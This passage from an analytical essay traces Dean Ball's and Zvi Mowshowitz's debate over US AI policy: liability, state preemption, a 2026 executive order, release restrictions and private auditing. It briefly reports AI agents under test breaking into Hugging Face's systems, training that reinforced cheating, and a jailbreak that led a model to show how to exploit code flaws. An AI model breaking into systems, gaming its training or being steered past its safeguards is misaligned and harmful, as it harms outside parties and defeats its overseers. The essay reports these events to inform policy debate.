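His new position undercuts much of his complaint about the amended SB 1047. If judges can be trusted to work out what reasonable care means for AI in general, it is harder to see why they would have failed under a California statute that applied the same standard only to catastrophes. His draft addressed his old worry about blaming toolmakers for other people's crimes, but only weakly. Under it, courts "should consider" whether a developer had published its model's weights, and whether anyone had the technical ability and legal authority to control the system when it caused harm, but neither factor would create a defense.

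Searches found no reply by Mowshowitz to *Be It Enacted* in his weekly posts of October 2025. He wrote about liability that month, but in response to other people. In *AI #138 Part 2*, he discussed polls showing that most Americans wanted to hold AI companies liable for harm caused by chatbots' advice. He thought chatbots probably could not survive under such a rule. As a rough test, he suggested asking whether it would be just to sue a human friend who had said the same thing.

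But he insisted on some standard of care, above all when AI hurts third parties or enables a catastrophe. For everyday cases, he thought existing law probably already allowed people to sue, which is close to Ball's view. They differ more over disasters, where a lawsuit may come too late or the company may be unable to pay. Ball had himself acknowledged the limits of suing after a catastrophe, and his disclosure rule partly addresses them.

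Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether the states' push to regulate AI was unusual. Ball said states were trying to regulate AI with a "rapaciousness" unprecedented for a new technology of this importance. He suspected that legislators were frustrated at having failed to regulate social media and were taking it out on AI. Responding to a similar charge from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, Mowshowitz wrote that states produce many terrible bills about every major technology and that some people do the thankless work of stopping them.

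One of Mowshowitz's own examples gives Ball some support. California's legislature had just passed AB 1064, a child safety bill that Mowshowitz thought might be impossible to comply with, because it required companion chatbots used by children to be "not foreseeably capable" of putting validation ahead of accuracy. The bill was stopped only at the last step, when Newsom vetoed it.

### The White House framework

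In March 2026 the White House released a four-page outline for federal AI legislation. Mowshowitz was glad that it left the decision to Congress. He was also surprised by how much he liked its free speech section, which called for a law to stop the federal government from coercing AI companies into changing content for partisan reasons. He pointed out that the executive branch was doing exactly that at the time.

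Mowshowitz objected to the section on preemption, which said that states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects national security. But the outline did not propose federal regulation of AI development either. It contained no transparency requirement and advised Congress against creating a new body to write AI rules. It mentioned frontier risks only as a matter for national security agencies, which were supposed to understand the models and plan for any concerns. Mowshowitz concluded that it was largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which New York had enacted in December, without replacing them. He had warned about an empty federal standard of this kind in July.

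The outline preserved general laws against fraud and harm to children, along with state control over zoning and the government's own use of AI. This did not much reassure Mowshowitz, who expected courts and agencies that did not understand AI to apply a patchwork of laws written for other purposes. That is also the best objection to Ball's reliance on the common law, although Mowshowitz did not direct it at Ball.

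A further clause would have stopped states from penalizing developers when a third party used their models to break the law. Mowshowitz took this to mean that developers would bear no responsibility, however negligent they had been. He may have read it too broadly, since the outline also let states enforce general laws against developers, and "penalize" might cover only fines. But the clause at least threatened the lawsuits on which Ball's proposal depended.

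Ball nevertheless supported the framework. Like Mowshowitz, he was "especially heartened" by the section on free speech, and he agreed that Congress should protect developers and users from government coercion. His support is hard to reconcile with his October draft, which offered mandatory disclosure as a modest concession in return for three years of limited preemption. The White House was now asking for much broader preemption without offering that concession. One could support the framework as a starting point for negotiation, but it lacked the part of Ball's plan most likely to win over people like Mowshowitz.

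It was also an unpromising way to get a law through Congress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement and major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan. Republican House leaders fully supported the framework, as reported in Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*, and Senator Ted Cruz was expected to lead the push for a bill. By July, attention had turned to the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock judged that the bill had the best federal safety framework yet but that its preemption clause was far too broad.

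### How far apart they are on state laws

Mowshowitz sees little value in much of the state regulation that Ball wanted to prevent. He had hoped that the Action Plan's pressure would fall on algorithmic discrimination bills, and he sided with the industry's lobbyists on AB 1064. But he wanted to protect the small group of laws aimed at frontier risks. He wrote in March that he could see himself accepting the White House framework if it exempted those laws and Congress wrote the rest well.

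Ball's October draft came fairly close to those terms. It would have replaced state disclosure rules with a federal one instead of exempting them from preemption, but the federal rule covered much of what SB 53 did. Ball supported that kind of rule because he thought there was already enough evidence that frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or work with dangerous biology. Mowshowitz supported SB 53 too, though he considered it very modest.

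Ball has since become more comfortable with states acting first. In a 2026 interview summarized by The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he was enthusiastic about states as laboratories for policy and worried that leaving decisions to a small circle of federal officials would make policy brittle. He pointed to the similar transparency provisions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He thought the real patchwork problems came from laws like Illinois's ban on AI mental health services. His 2025 draft had treated state disclosure rules as part of the problem, but if states copy one another's rules, Congress has much less conflict to remove.

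They still disagree about whether disclosure is enough for now. In *Be It Enacted*, Ball argued that AI was "too nascent for novel statute" beyond these modest duties, and asked politicians for a few years of restraint while the country worked out what it wanted from the technology. Mowshowitz was less patient, for reasons he had given in an exchange the month before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed that corporations with widely held shares develop advanced AI under stronger corporate governance and a government-defined framework for responsible development. Ball joked that Bostrom had reinvented capitalism "with the rule of law and light regulation." In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz replied that this was the bare minimum and the country lacked even that. He wrote that corporate governance was weak at most of the leading companies, and that the government seemed more interested in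 preventing a framework than in writing one.

The length of Ball's learning period matters for the same reason. If Congress had passed his draft immediately, the period would have lasted until late 2028. Mowshowitz had already written in his review of the Action Plan that refining frameworks and publishing standards might seem insufficient to people who expected AGI in 2028.

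## The executive order of June 2026 and what should replace it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Bullock observed that the White House had until then mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI while trying to preempt state safety laws. The White House now vetoed some of Anthropic's plans to let more organizations use the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to do so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, at the risk of worsening its already poor relationship with the White House. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

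President Trump then called off the signing of an executive order on advanced models, saying he thought it was too burdensome. On June 2 he signed almost the same text.

### The order and its disclaimer

The order gave federal agencies two months to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The results would determine which models counted as "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The blog post *The Government Just Told OpenAI to Slow GPT-5.6 Down* reports that the order also stated that it did not authorize any "governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of releases.

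Both men thought the order created de facto licensing. Ball wrote that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime." Mowshowitz expected every frontier developer to volunteer, because none could risk telling the President no.

Ball found the secrecy egregious. Most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so they might not know whether the order covered the model they were training. He bet that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than 10^26 FLOP. He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. In a June interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he worried that the government would one day test models the public doesn't know exist, against standards nobody may disclose. Hashim quoted him in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* as "fairly confident this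 is a mistake," though Ball considered it only a small-to-medium one.

Mowshowitz listed more faults. He thought officials could drag out the process, demand concessions, or decide which companies got early access. The National Security Agency seemed likely to run the tests, but he wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to do it. He thought the 30 days might also shut out independent testers. He also objected that the order covered only cyberattacks and did nothing about models that a company uses internally without releasing.

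Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed about what to compare the order with. When the order seemed to have been abandoned, Ball had agreed with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that its testing regime was probably worse than nothing. Mowshowitz thought doing nothing was no longer a real option and preferred a flawed procedure to none. He gave Ball's departure from government as a reason not to expect anything better. He told readers to be happy about the order compared with the alternatives, but warned of a "substantial chance" that they would regret it.

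Mowshowitz also wrote that anyone who read the order the way critics had read SB 1047 would be "rightfully having a conniption fit," because the order gave the executive branch "essentially unlimited leverage." He regretted that the country had not passed rules that were harder to abuse when people were still carefully debating clauses to restrain a badly behaved government. Critics like Ball, who focused on the bill's worst cases, did much of that debating. SB 1047 would have been only a partial remedy, because a California law could not have stopped federal officials from using federal powers. But the safety plans and test results it required might have given those officials a better basis for judgment.

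### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released its next frontier model, Fable 5, on June 9. The Commerce Department soon barred foreigners from using Fable or Mythos, which essentially forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the controls came with about 90 minutes' notice. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak had led Fable to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit them. Ball called the move "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or just extremely hawkish about security.

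Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 in the usual way. The government would approve customers individually, and Steptoe reported that about 20 organizations got access. There was no public list and no way to apply.

In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called the policy "maximally terrible," though he was glad that the government did not seem to be singling out Anthropic and had given up its policy of doing nothing. A critic reminded him that three weeks earlier he had told people to be happy about the order. Mowshowitz agreed that this was fair and wrote that "happy" had been the wrong word. But he maintained that the order resulted from the government's alarm and had not caused the restrictions. He argued that the White House would have acted without the order, and that the agencies had not yet built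 the system it described.

Ball thought events had proved him right. They did show that a developer could need the government's permission in practice, whatever the order said, but not that the order was responsible. Commerce used export controls, a power it already had, and the White House had held back Mythos before the order existed. Mowshowitz was right about that, but this also weakens his own case for the order. If the order had changed so little by late June, it had not yet provided the more predictable process that was supposed to make it better than no order.

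Ball also made a more specific prediction, which failed. He wrote that until the government had some kind of safety standard, it would refuse every request to release such a model to the public. He doubted that it could write a good standard soon, because he knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. But AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported that Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Commerce's own AI lab had tested the model's new safety filter. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive." Altman had good reason to flatter officials who could delay his next model, but the talks had taken weeks,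 while Ball had feared an indefinite delay.

OpenAI held back its model at the government's request and released it once officials dropped their objections, which is what Ball and Mowshowitz meant by de facto licensing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted," which may be true as a matter of law.

The two men differed more over how much harm delay would do. Ball argued that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in its first few months on sale, and that investors were building data centers on the assumption that American AI companies could sell to the whole world. Mowshowitz thought the first few weeks of delay did almost no harm. He put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly nine months, so a two-month review would still leave seven. He worried more that the restrictions slowed releases without slowing development, leaving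 the public further behind the models companies had internally.

### Ball's plan for private auditors

Ball offered his alternative in *What Should Be Done*, a list of 35 points published in late June. He agreed with the administration that the danger was serious, and blamed the officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year dismissing it. He regretted not opposing them more forcefully when he worked in the White House. He also rejected the charge that people who had warned about AI had brought on the crackdown. Mowshowitz rejected it too, comparing it to blaming the March 2020 lockdowns on people who had warned about Covid that January.

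The plan starts with safety and security frameworks. California and New York had enacted laws requiring frontier developers to publish them, and the Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill. Ball wanted Congress to make publication a federal requirement. But publication alone does not show outsiders whether a company follows its framework, or tell them much about recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses its models to do the research that produces better models. He therefore wanted outside experts to audit both companies' compliance with their frameworks and their recursive self-improvement.

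He thought private organizations would do this better than a government agency. They could pay enough to attract top technical staff, obtain computing power quickly, and invent new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust them more than an American agency. A federal agency or council would certify the organizations, as governments license accountants, and different auditors could specialize in cyberattacks, biology or recursive self-improvement. Ball had been writing about this idea for 18 months. Fathom, an organization he is affiliated with, calls such bodies independent verification organizations.

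Congress could require the largest developers to obtain certification, or it could reward those that did. A certified company might receive a safe harbor, meaning some protection from liability, or the government might buy models only from certified companies. Ball also expected pressure from the market, since large corporations and insurers would avoid a company that had lost its certificate.

The plan regulates the developer more than the model, which fits Ball's old complaint that computing thresholds go out of date. Developers also produce many models, and future ones may change daily and differ for each user. Above all, some of the greatest risks may come from models that a company never releases. Mowshowitz had made this last point against the June order, so Ball's plan answers one of his main objections.

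Ball himself raised the most obvious criticism, that auditors would only check companies against the companies' own rules. He replied that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that the leading developers are best placed to write a good first version. Auditors working inside several companies would then learn what works, and within a few years their findings could lead to common standards. He was neutral about whether the auditors or a government agency should eventually write them.

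This is a reasonable defense of where to start, but it doesn't explain why a company would adopt a stricter framework if a lax one would earn the same certificate. A commenter on Hyperdimensional raised this problem and asked what leverage auditors would have in the meantime. The commenter suggested that auditors look for gains a company had given up for safety, because meeting an easy standard would not be enough to produce that evidence.

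### Turning the plan into law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already proposed a bill close to Ball's plan. Their Great American AI Act, published as a discussion draft in June, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent verification organizations licensed by CAISI. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these organizations would assess the frameworks' adequacy as well as developers' compliance. The bill therefore addresses the problem of companies writing their own rules better than Ball's plan does, provided that a poor assessment has consequences.

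Ball called the draft imperfect but a "giant leap" for Congress. Preemption was again the obstacle. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted the draft's three-year restriction on state laws. Ball thought frontier development was plainly interstate commerce and deserved a preemptive federal law, and he compared blanket opponents of preemption to the anti-federalists of the founding era. Some of that opposition came from his own side of politics. The conservative congressman Chip Roy told reporters that preemption was a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

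Illinois moved first, on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reported that the audits begin in January 2028 and that companies must publish summaries. If recursive self-improvement arrives within a year or two, as some expect, it could come before the first audits.

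An incident at OpenAI showed why auditors need a legal right of access. In July, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three independent investigators, working with the evaluation group METR, spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed how the agents had cooperated. But the scope they had agreed with the company excluded how the behavior arose during training, according to MINT Lab. That left out one of the most important parts of the incident, since OpenAI itself reported that training had reinforced complex cheating.

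Ball's plan also leaves open who would pay the auditors. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing institute AVERI, has suggested pooling money from the industry, or letting companies pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. He cited financial auditing as a warning against letting auditors depend on their clients.

### The exchange after Ball joined OpenAI

Ball started at OpenAI on the day Pritzker signed the Illinois law. His team, Strategic Futures, also works on the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the most important decisions would increasingly be about models that companies had not yet released, and that he could not think clearly about such institutions from outside. He stayed on at the Foundation for American Innovation as a non-resident fellow (Graves and Bodach, 2026, *Dean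 Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*).

The move gave Ball a conflict of interest. By his own account, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all expressed support for something like his auditing plan, and a safe harbor could be worth a great deal to them. He had held the view long before taking the job, and he said the plan did not represent OpenAI. Still, readers now have more reason to check whether his proposals would bind his employer.

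The exchange also became more one-sided. In July, Ball said that hostile replies had made his quick public posts useless to him as a source of feedback. Mowshowitz often responds to those posts, so Ball had less reason to continue the exchange. Searches found no direct reply by Mowshowitz to *What Should Be Done*, though he discussed many of the same questions in August.

On August 3 Ball wrote that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well." Mowshowitz rejected this the next day in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. He thought good odds would require far more than moderate prudence, including a degree of international cooperation with little precedent. He also thought the industry was not showing even moderate prudence, and the Hugging Face incident supports him on this second point. OpenAI had left its agents with a route to the internet, and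 by his account nobody checked on them for a week.

Mowshowitz was more hopeful about auditors than his host, Nathan Labenz, who said that auditors had told him for years that their first priority was to be invited back. Mowshowitz replied that a company could not fake an alignment test for long, because if it claimed that a model was honest and the model lied, users would expose it within 48 hours. That check may work for released models, but users cannot test models that stay inside the company, which are the ones both men worry about most.

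Mowshowitz wanted strict liability instead of rules about training methods. He would let companies decide how to make AI safe and punish them if they failed. If an AI did something that would be a crime for a person who intended it, he would hold the developer responsible, however careful the developer had been. This is stricter than the reasonable care standard he preferred for SB 1047. It also conflicts with Ball's safe harbor, which would reduce exposure to lawsuits for companies that submit to inspection and are certified. Liability alone is weak against the largest disasters, as Ball pointed out in 2025.

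Ball and Mowshowitz had come to disagree less about the pace of AI development. In a Hyperdimensional post before the June order, Ball had said he opposed pauses and bans on AI. In the comments he told a congressman that he remained skeptical of existential risk, except that he thought an AI might plausibly design a bioweapon capable of wiping out humanity. By early August he had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that raised the possibility of a temporary slowdown, though the slower pace would still be much faster than the current one. Mowshowitz wanted any slowdown to limit training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models, because delaying public releases might not slow development at all.

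Ball sounded less confident by October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he predicted that AI-related cyberattacks would get worse and that much of frontier AI governance would be "built in a state of crisis." He still rejected the idea that machines would inevitably displace people, noting that unemployment was much lower than its believers would have predicted. But he conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might "have to go out the window." Mowshowitz had pressed him on that possibility in March.

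### The White House accord

By then the administration had adopted a voluntary version of outside auditing. In late September, Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Non-exhaustive searches found no comment on the accord by Ball or Mowshowitz.

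Like Ball's plan, the accord relies on private auditors, but the companies joined it voluntarily. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, saw a large loophole and asked in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but Ball's plan includes government certification to deal with the same problem. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also reported that the companies had set January dates for their control standards, so they are due to hire the auditors before agreeing on what the auditors should check.
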